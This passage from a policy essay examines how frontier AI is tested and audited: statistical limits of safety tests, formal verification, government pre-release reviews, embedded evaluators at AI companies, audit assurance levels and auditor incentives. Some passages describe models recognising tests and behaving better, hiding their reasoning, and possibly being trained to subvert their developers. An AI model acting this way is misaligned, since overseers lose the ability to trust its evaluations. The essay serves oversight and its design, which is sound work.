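| 0 | About 3,000 | 74% |
| 1 | About 4,740 | 92% |
| 2 | About 6,300 | 97% |

Retakes undermine all three tests. A system that fails exactly once in 1,000 cases has a 5% chance of passing any one of them. If its developer can take a test ten times and report only the best result, the chance of passing at least once rises to 40%. The standard should require developers to register every attempt before it starts.

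The 3/n rule also assumes that trials are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when an agent based on a model called Sonnet repeatedly ran 87 tasks, about 78% of the variation in its results was between tasks and the rest was between runs of the same task. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of repeats per task and ρ is the share of variation between tasks. If a laboratory runs 300 tasks 100 times each and ρ is 0.78, its 30,000 trials count as about 380 independent ones, and the bound is about 1 in 130.

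A test also doesn't measure how a system performs on cases unlike those tested. Suppose a laboratory tries a hospital triage system on 30,000 adult cases without a failure, but a tenth of the hospital's patients are children. If the system fails with one child in 100, its overall failure rate is 1 in 1,000, ten times the upper bound of 1 in 10,000 that the test seemed to establish.

The 3/n rule does not hold against attackers, because it bounds the average failure rate over randomly drawn cases, whereas an attacker searches for a wording that works and then reuses it. A model could pass 30,000 random requests and still fail on every request that contains a certain odd phrase. Once someone posts that phrase online, the earlier bound no longer applies.

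The following table applies all this to the invented hospital group Cedar, which wants to buy a triage assistant.

| What the standard fixes | Entry for Cedar's triage assistant |
|---|---|
| Claim | The assistant ranks a patient who needs immediate care as non-urgent in fewer than 1 in 1,000 such cases |
| Tasks and holder | Past emergency cases from hospitals that never shared data with the vendor; an outside laboratory holds them |
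| System | The vendor's named model version, with Cedar's instructions and access to patient records |
| Effort to find failures | Notes as nurses typed them, including misspellings and missing vital signs |
| Trials | 4,740 adults and 4,740 children, each patient once |
| Pass mark | At most one failure in each group; every attempt counts |
| Retest | New model version, changed instructions, a new type of clinic, or one year |

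### What tests miss

Many benchmarks give a model one try at each question, which hides inconsistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions come in families of four close variants. For a family's first question to qualify, at least one of five models had to get it wrong in at least one of four attempts.

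The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in each question family, they averaged 85.8%, and the weakest of the five scored 80.5%. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. Because Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already missed, the scores don't show how often models fail on easy questions in general. The drop is still informative, since the same models faced the same questions under both measures. It matters most for agents, whose errors accumulate over a job. An agent that gets each step right 97% of the time, with independent errors, completes a ten-step job without a mistake 74% of the time.

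The agent in *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* passed 24 of its 87 tasks at least once in five runs, but only 12 in all five. Its success rate could accurately be reported as 28% (at least one pass), 19% (the average per run) or 14% (five passes out of five). A standard has to choose the figure that fits the claim. For a dangerous ability, such as breaking into a power company, the right figure is the share of tasks passed at least once, because one pass in five is alarming. A buyer who wants dependable work needs the share passed every time.

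Models also increasingly recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the document that describes the model's safety testing, recorded more signs of this in November 2026, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Suppose a model passes all 30,000 test cases but recognizes 90% of them as tests and behaves better because of it. Testers can then use only the other 3,000 to judge how it acts when it believes the stakes are real, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Testers don't know the true percentage, because they mostly detect recognition by reading the model's written reasoning, and a model may notice a test without mentioning it. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, reported in December 2026 that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what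 their reasoning shows.

Testers can make tests more like real use by rebuilding tasks from real sessions, with names removed, and keeping the typing errors, irrelevant files and half-finished work that invented tasks usually lack. They can also run each task in two versions, one obviously artificial and one realistic. If the model behaves differently in the two, the artificial results deserve little weight. Realistic testing costs more than an ordinary benchmark and raises privacy problems. It is also hard for agents that can take real actions, since nobody will let a model move actual money for a test.

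Testing can also continue after release, when the cases are real. NewsGhana reports that CAISI's agreements with developers cover assessments both before and after deployment. Suppose a service answers 10 million requests a day, and reviewers read a random 10,000 a day for 30 days without finding a failure. By the 3/n rule, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 100,000, a stronger result than most laboratories could obtain before release. If the reviewers notice only half of the failures they read, the bound doubles to 1 in 50,000.

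However, random sampling is poor at catching a few determined attackers. If 1,000 of that month's 300 million requests were malicious, the reviewers would expect to read only one of them. Monitoring therefore also needs automatic alarms for suspicious patterns. Monitoring can't work once the developer has published the model's weights because, as Khan points out, the developer can no longer observe what happens.

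### Machine-checked proof for software components

Programmers can prove that some ordinary software meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program must do. Such a proof is stronger evidence than any number of trials because it holds for every input the specification covers. A separate program, called a proof checker, verifies each step. According to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, programmers have rewritten the small core of Lean, a widely used checker, in several languages, so a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in another.

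A 100-byte file can take about 10^240 different forms, so 30,000 trials cover almost none of them, whereas a proof covers them all, including the one an attacker would pick.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Work of this kind used to take experts years. Claude turned the libraries' existing fuzz tests into mathematical specifications and wrote proofs for 239 entry points, the places where a test feeds data into a library. An independent tool, Rocq, checked the proofs.

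The attempt also exposed bugs that years of ordinary testing had missed. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a Ukrainian news report, lists one that appeared in an image decoder only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory, and another in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files. Claude fixed the bugs it found and proved the corrected versions.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the proofs show only that programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check, for inputs under 64 MB. A library could meet this standard and still return the wrong answer every time. The proofs also assume a simulated Linux environment on a type of processor called RISC-V, and cover only programs that do one thing at a time. They don't cover the different machine code produced when a company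 compiles the same library for another processor.

Errors can also be in the software that a proof depends on. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer who blogs as kirancodes describes fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a compression library, and finding a memory bug in Lean's runtime, the code that supports Lean programs as they run. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic researchers found previously unknown flaws in the Rust compiler and in the part of Linux that checks small programs before the system runs them. Other software relies on both to catch mistakes.

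The largest gap in formal verification is the AI model itself. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that before anyone can verify an application, someone must write down formally how it should behave. Nobody has a formal definition of "doesn't help a beginner make a pathogen" that covers every possible conversation. Standards can reasonably call for proofs of the software around a model, such as the code that reads uploaded files, checks permissions or keeps an agent inside its test environment. A certificate based on a proof should include the specification and its assumptions, since a buyer learns almost nothing from "formally verified" alone.

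### Government reviews before release

CAISI, which reviews frontier models for the US government, has had voluntary testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed similar ones in May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models, and looked mainly at risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons. CAISI had no permanent legal basis at that point. The UK's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models by agreement with developers.

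President Trump created the other channel with an executive order on June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). The order requires security agencies to build classified tests of models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

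Thirty days is enough for 30,000 trials if software can grade them. If people graded them at five minutes each, the work would take about 16 full-time staff a month.

The order states that it authorizes no mandatory license or preclearance, but officials had blocked releases by August, so the distinction between voluntary and mandatory review is less clear in practice. The review framework was still secret in September, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say who took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say that the company had submitted its Astra model, and he called the process productive.

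Semafor partly defends the secrecy, arguing that the government has little to hide yet and that knowledge of new hacking abilities is worth keeping private. That justifies keeping the test tasks secret, but not hiding which kinds of ability the government tests, how a developer can appeal, or what follows from a bad result. The government could publish all of that without revealing the questions.

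The order also gives the NSA director the final say on the threshold and which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside technical expert able to catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors while the agencies still make the final decision.

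### Duties that depend on unfinished test methods

Several proposals would make testing compulsory. OpenAI's blueprint would require the most capable models to undergo a CAISI evaluation before public release, once the center has the staff. Khan, of the Institute for Security and Technology, objects that this requirement and others, including audits and comparable public reports, depend on methods that don't exist yet. There is no agreed way to measure loss of control of a model or recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that speeds up the development of better AI. Khan thinks even cyber and weapons tests lack agreed methods.

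The objection is strongest for loss of control and self-improvement. It is weaker for cyber and weapons risks, where CAISI has done dozens of evaluations. Tests for those risks mostly lack agreed task sets, levels of effort and pass marks, which a standards agency could settle fairly quickly. A law could require tests for cyber and weapons risks first. For the other risks, it could require developers to disclose what they measure and how, and set a date for official methods. If private verifiers used their own methods in the meantime, as the FRONTIER Act would allow, their results might not be comparable.

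Khan also warns that the blueprint would have CAISI develop the methods with the developers and rely on measurements that the developers supply. Some of this is unavoidable because most of the expertise is inside the companies, but Khan wants published methods, independent validation and a public body with the final say on the text.

Under the blueprint, CAISI could recommend changes but couldn't block a release, and if it missed its deadline the developer could go ahead. The effect of the testing duty would therefore depend on CAISI's capacity. Suppose five developers each release four major versions a year and each evaluation takes one team six weeks. That is 120 team-weeks of work, which three teams could just manage if the releases were evenly spaced. If four arrived in the same month, at least one would be released untested. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic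 permission. Anthropic's own proposal, published eight days after OpenAI's, would let the government block or reverse a release that fails. A badly designed test could then keep a harmless model off the market, so the methods would need to be sound before the power took effect.

Khan argues that if Congress displaced the state statutes before federal test methods were ready, SB 53's working requirements would disappear while the federal system replacing them couldn't yet function.

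## Auditing AI companies

Suppose an outside laboratory tests the flagship chatbot of Alder, the invented leading developer, and finds nothing wrong, while Alder's engineers are running an unreleased successor that has permission to change the company's own code. The test result is correct, but it covers only a small part of the risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) calls this an abstraction error, treating one part of a company as if it stood for the whole. Audits are meant to prevent that error, so the auditor also examines models that customers never see, the computers that run them and the people who decide what to release.

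An AI system can also be unsafe after passing a test for other reasons. The company may loosen a filter or add a tool after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm as part of an agent that makes many tool calls in sequence. A company may guard its public service well but leave the servers that store its model weights exposed. A thief who copies the weights can then run the model without the safeguards that the testers approved.

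### An audit from start to finish

An audit starts with its scope. Alder and its auditor write down the claims to examine, each of which should be possible to disprove with evidence. For example, Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, is examining four claims inside OpenAI. One is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any subversion, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

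The audit should cover models that Alder uses only internally. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, developers gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, access to their most capable internal models and information on how their staff used and monitored AI. Auditors should also be free to widen the scope if they find something unexpected.

An auditor with black-box access can send a model requests and read the replies. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's inner workings, and white-box access gives a full view. The auditor also needs to talk with staff and see records of decisions, past incidents and computer use. The audited company will worry about its trade secrets, but merging companies already handle this problem with "clean teams", whose members may read the other side's confidential files but stay out of decisions where that knowledge would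 create a conflict of interest.

Some protections can make an audit's evidence less reliable. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that laboratories and evaluators discussed having company employees observe the outside teams at work. An engineer is unlikely to report a broken rule with a company observer in the room. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Brundage and colleagues say that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do.

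The auditor then gathers evidence, mostly by comparing what Alder wrote with what it did. This usually means taking samples, and small samples often miss violations. Suppose Alder's staff made 200 decisions under its safety policy last year, and five of them broke the policy. An auditor who checks 20 decisions at random has a 59% chance of missing all five. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, the auditor would have to check 90.

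Interviews fill some of the gaps, but staff opinions can be poor evidence. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated the answers as very weak evidence because employees put little effort into them and one person's speed is different from a company's.

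Each finding should state what the auditor saw for itself and what it accepted on the company's word. For example, "The company followed its release procedure for this model" is a useful finding if the auditor read the records of that release, but it doesn't show whether the company will follow the procedure for the next one.

Alder then gets a chance to correct the auditor's errors, such as misreading a log or confusing two versions of a model, but it shouldn't negotiate the conclusions. Companies often fix problems before publication, so readers may never learn about them. METR handled this well when it reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It published its original review beside an updated one that took account of planned changes to the report, with an appendix listing the differences (METR, 2026).

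The full report should go to Alder's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary or a redacted version. The full and public versions can be very different. When outside testers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, the company received a 61-page report and the public received a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The testers couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

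Finally, audit findings go out of date, so Brundage and colleagues propose that each one list its assumptions and lapse automatically when any of them fails. A finding about how Alder's board handles safety might last a year, but one about its release checks should lapse at the next major release. A finding about filter settings is out of date as soon as Alder changes them, so automated monitoring has to detect the change. Slow publication also shortens the time a finding is useful. On November 5, 2026, METR published a review of the risk from models that Anthropic had on July 15, sixteen weeks earlier.

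### Compliance and acceptable risk

A compliance audit checks whether a company did what the law and its own published policies require, not whether the remaining risk is low enough. Suppose a company called Alder has a policy against releasing any model that raises a beginner's success rate at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 30 percentage points. Alder tests a new model, measures an increase of 28 points and releases it. A compliance auditor would confirm that Alder ran the test and kept to its limit. Alder would also have passed, by a wider margin, if it had set the limit at 60 points.

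Illinois requires a compliance audit. Governor JB Pritzker signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, SB 315, on July 6, 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, set out the terms:

- **Timing:** A large frontier developer must retain an independent third party for a yearly audit, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first meets the law's thresholds, whichever is later.
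- **Subject:** The auditor examines the developer's compliance with the Act and its internal controls for compliance.
- **Competence:** The auditor must have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in the safety of frontier models, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.
- **Findings:** The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain each deviation and recommend improvements.
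- **Publication:** Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send it to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general.
- **Records:** The developer must keep the report for the life of the model plus five years.

The only safeguard against conflicts of interest that Levi and colleagues mention is that the auditor must be independent. They do not describe a ban on auditors who own shares in the developer or also advise it. A state that copies the clause could add an explicit check for such conflicts.

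It could also send regulators the whole report. As Levi and colleagues describe the clause, Illinois officials receive the redacted copy, so they may know no more than the public does. The reference to generally accepted auditing standards is also weaker than it sounds, because AI auditors, unlike accountants, are still developing theirs.

The Illinois audit also has a coverage gap because of its compute threshold. An auditor could find full compliance without looking closely at the two Alder models below 10^26 operations.

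The FRONTIER Act's yearly audit of large developers would check only compliance. For very large developers, the bill adds independent verifiers, who would judge whether a developer had achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". Rep. Lori Trahan's office explains that mitigation is acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The verifiers would work continuously and could see unredacted records at any time.

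That test could permit a lot of danger. If a model had a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected cost would be $1 billion a year. Alder earns $20 billion a year, so it could plausibly argue that the benefits are larger. But most of the disaster's victims would not be Alder's customers or shareholders. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would protect them better, although verifiers can't yet reliably estimate such probabilities.

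### The four assurance levels

Two auditors can reach the same favorable conclusion after doing very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence readers can place in an audit's findings.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model, with the option to turn safety filters off; limited internal documents; interviews with key staff | Most of what the company says about itself |
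| 2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to key systems; samples of training logs; records of computer use, incidents and decisions; interviews across departments | That the areas sampled are typical, and that the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| 3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; authority to examine any system or decision; continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works, and that at least one auditor is honest and competent |
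| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything in level 3, plus tamper-evident logs, inspections at short notice and several independent audit teams | That nobody has invented an unknown way to cheat or broken well-studied cryptography |

At level 1, an auditor can discover that a model writes working attack code, or that a company's documents contradict its public policy. The auditor probably won't discover an ability that takes skill to draw out. At level 2, the auditor repeats some of the company's tests and checks that customers get the model it examined. It can catch carelessness or selective reporting, but a company determined to hide a training run could still succeed.

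Level 3 closes much of that gap through compute accounting, which means tracking what all of a company's chips are doing. This is difficult because the accounts must be precise enough to reveal a secret training run that uses only a small share of the total. Suppose Alder has 100,000 chips that each perform 10^15 useful operations a second. Together they perform about 3 × 10^27 operations a year, so a secret training run of 10^26 operations would use only about 3% of them.

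The tools for level 3 audits are immature. These audits call for cryptographic records that show how a company trained each model, and for automated alerts when a model or its use changes. Researchers have tested some secure systems that let auditors and companies work without exposing their secrets to each other, but only on small models outside commercial use. Level 3 also needs several accredited auditors and funding from a source other than the company, and these arrangements are unfinished. Level 4 is meant to detect cheating by a well-funded opponent, as arms control inspectors try to do. It adds checks on the chips themselves, including destroying samples to look for tampering, and would probably need government involvement.

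In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues thought that level 3 might be possible in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027 if significant investment began soon, though they called both dates uncertain. They recommended level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They roughly estimated that level 1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, level 2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year. For Alder, $5 million a year would be 0.025% of revenue. Several of the co-authors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out such assessments, so they have an interest in more of them being done.

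### METR inside Anthropic

In its longest study of Anthropic, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The study ran from August 12 to October 29, 2026, and Anthropic supplied data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a small news blog, says the study took about two and a half full-time people and 15 interviews. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

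METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Infobae reports that Anthropic's document on an earlier model, Haiku 5.5, put the factor at 1.7, and that METR's estimate was higher because it included unreleased models. An outsider with only public data could not have included them.

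Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR was allowed to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

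McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speedup would show other developers how to go faster. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the evidence from competitors, but a weaker one for keeping it from a government agency whose own experts could check it in private.

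In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the August 2026 report that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. So an auditor can accept a company's conclusion about risk and still doubt that it applied its own policy correctly.

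The embedded program is separate from both reviews. Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access. According to NDTV, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, a French news report, adds that Anthropic will generally try to share design details when the stakes justify it. Other METR researchers can't see the team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

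Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR can object publicly without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is still developing a middle tier, in which evaluators would publish without approval but accept redactions that they could dispute.

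These terms came out of a negotiation. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control as recently as October 5, although Anthropic disputes that this describes all of its discussions. No law sets minimum terms for these voluntary arrangements, so the next evaluator may get less favorable ones.

### OpenAI's four embedded assessors

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that OpenAI linked the program to its commitments under the White House Accord. Each organization has a separate task:

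- **Apollo Research** has a team of six for four months to examine the claims about subversion. It can use selected models, versions saved during training, training data and records of flagged behavior.
- **METR** is looking for misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. It sets its own priorities within that run, but it had proposed a much broader survey.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
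- **Goodfire** studies the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers make improvements.

OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Under a stricter rule, Apollo cannot publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

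Critics argue that this program falls short of the "employee-like access" Altman promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must inform OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards for such work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

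The rule on contacts seems to me the most damaging limit, because an auditor most needs to hear from employees the company would not have chosen. Thezvi points out that none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. That check would be the core of a compliance audit, so OpenAI could complete the whole program without a compliance audit.

### Grading the arrangements

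The table gives each arrangement the highest level for which it meets all the requirements on duration, access and evidence. An arrangement that lasts long enough for level 2 but restricts interviews stays at level 1. Each grade applies only to the questions that the arrangement covers, not to the whole company.

| Arrangement | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| METR's study of acceleration at Anthropic | 1, with some level 2 evidence | Eleven weeks, internal data and interviews, but one question about speed and no examination of safeguards |
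| METR's embedded team at Anthropic | 1 so far, on course for 2 | Access to systems and staff fits level 2, but the team had been there only about seven weeks by early December |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Below 1 | Reviews one chapter of a report and needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | 1, close to 2 | Four months and varied evidence, but OpenAI limits contact with staff |
| METR at OpenAI | 1 | One training run, chosen by agreement with OpenAI |
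| Transluce at OpenAI | 1 | Six weeks on one set of tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | None | Mostly technical help for the company's own researchers |
| Illinois audit | Open | The clause sets no minimum duration or depth of access, as Levi and colleagues describe it |
| Independent verifier under the FRONTIER Act | Probably 2 at first | Legal access resembles level 3, but the monitoring tools for level 3 are not ready |

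The grade for METR's embedded team is the most debatable. Six people with broad access may learn more than a larger team with a narrow list of documents. But Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory, since they will spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents. The sampling example above supports his argument. Broad access lets a team choose what to read, but the team still needs time to read enough, so a legislature that wants level 2 audits should specify staff time as well as access.

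### Will audits become box-ticking?

A company can satisfy a checklist without becoming safer. If Alder's policy promises "adversarial testing before each release", one afternoon of halfhearted attacks would meet that requirement. An auditor who confirms only that the testing took place would be correct but would provide almost no evidence of safety.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge the danger and propose that auditors choose their own measures instead of just validating the company's, and that they protect their criteria from gaming. They also propose that companies, philanthropists and insurers fund studies of how good the audits are. I think these remedies would help, but they depend on auditors having the skill and time to use their freedom.

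An overseer could also test an auditor directly by planting ten realistic policy violations in the company's records before the audit, with the company's help. If the auditor found six of the ten, along with 12 genuine violations, a rough estimate would be that it had found 60% of the genuine violations too, so there were 20 in all and it missed eight. The estimate of missed violations would be too low if the planted ones were easier to find than the genuine ones, but the test would still expose an auditor who was only reading the policy documents.

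In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), who studies AI risk, worries that talk of auditing is premature. Like Khan, Cotra objects that there are no settled methods for measuring loss of control. Cotra adds that companies don't yet make standardized safety claims that outsiders can verify. Both problems would remain even with better auditors.

The objection is weaker for ordinary compliance. An auditor can already check whether a company ran the tests it promised, restricted access to its model weights and followed its release procedure, so laws can require those checks now. For loss of control, laws should require the auditor to publish its methods and list the questions it couldn't answer. They should also let it report "unable to determine" without treating that as a pass. Apollo has already agreed that its public reports on OpenAI will include the questions it couldn't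 assess.

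## Choosing, licensing and paying the auditors

Suppose Alder, the invented leading developer, pays an audit firm $5 million a year, and the firm has three other clients that pay the same. If the firm reports that Alder broke its own safety policy, Alder can hire another auditor next year, which would cut the firm's revenue by a quarter. If the firm describes the same lapse as minor, it probably keeps the contract. This can affect the report even without a bribe, because an audit involves many small judgments about which records to read and which lapses are serious.

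Most current arrangements leave this incentive in place. In Illinois the developer hires its own auditor. According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis of a state auditing bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the Illinois auditor must disclose its staff's conflicts of interest and its procedures for managing them, which is weaker than a ban. The White House Accord is looser still because it doesn't specify who qualifies as an auditor. In *the giant loophole in the White House AI deal*, Desai (2026) objects that the accord also doesn't define independence or set rules for handling conflicts, so a firm could help design a developer's controls and then judge whether they work. The accord does have this gap, though Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI assessments and would probably gain from stricter rules on who qualifies.

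### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how payment affects auditors comes from pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. In 1996 the state's High Court ordered plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times a year, measures pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the state regulator.

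Plants could buy an audit report for as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements, so some auditors presumably never took them. Reports sold at these prices even though the rules looked strict. Audit teams needed technical degrees and had to recertify every two years. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for false reports.

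Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year trial of a different system. Working with the regulator, they took all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept hiring their own auditors. The new rules made four changes:

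- **Assignment:** The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- **Payment:** A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $960). Plants under the old system reported paying 24,000 on average.
- **Rechecks:** Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Accuracy pay:** In the second year, the least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

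Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors in advance. Comparing these with the auditors' readings showed that 29% of audits there falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 23 percentage points less likely to do this, a drop of about 80%. Average pollution from plants under the new rules also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, and the dirtiest plants cut the most.

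In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. Firms wrote more accurate reports when the plant didn't choose and pay them, even when the researchers compared each firm with itself, so the trial did more than replace dishonest firms with honest ones.

The trial can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. They argue that the changes support each other. With rechecks alone, auditors would have a reason to build a reputation for leniency, because plants would still be choosing them. Random assignment wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for the measurements.

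*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a companion report for the project's funder, found that more inspections did little without more penalties. The same project raised government inspections at some plants from 1.4 to 3.1 a year. Inspectors issued more than twice as many citations, but costly penalties hardly rose, and preliminary results showed no significant fall in pollution.

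### From 473 plants to a handful of developers

Duflo and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to other sectors. The result about incentives probably does apply to AI, because it doesn't depend on anything specific to wastewater. If anything, the pressure on auditors is greater in AI. An audit team in Gujarat could serve up to 15 plants, whereas an auditor of frontier developers might have only three or four clients and would lose much of its income if one left.

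Random assignment is a harder remedy to copy because it works best with many auditors and many clients. Suppose there are five very large developers and four qualified auditors, and past jobs or investments rule out two of the auditors for one developer, Alder. The lottery can then pick only from the other two, and both know they are likely to be assigned to Alder again.

Rechecks depend on measurement, which is harder for AI than for wastewater. Two experts who read the same safety plan may honestly disagree about whether it is adequate. Rechecks would still work for factual findings, such as whether Alder ran a test before a release or who had access to its model weights. If an auditor reports 40 such findings, five of them false, and a second team rechecks eight at random, that team has a 69% chance of checking at least one of the false ones.

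Secrecy is another obstacle because every extra AI audit team sees trade secrets, whereas a college technician learns little of commercial value from a chimney sample. The second team could work on Alder's premises with Alder's equipment, which would limit leaks but also let Alder know exactly what the team was checking.

In Gujarat, the researchers could estimate a fair flat fee because the work was similar from plant to plant, but audits of AI companies vary much more. A firm with a fixed fee also makes more money by doing less work, so the contract should set a minimum amount of staff time.

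### What financial auditing did and didn't fix

The United States faced the same conflict in corporate accounting. The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after hiding debts. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had also earned large consulting fees from it. In 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which put auditors of public companies under a new private nonprofit body, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board decides who may audit public companies, investigates auditors and fines them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, adopted rules in 2003 that restrict the other services an auditor may sell to a client.

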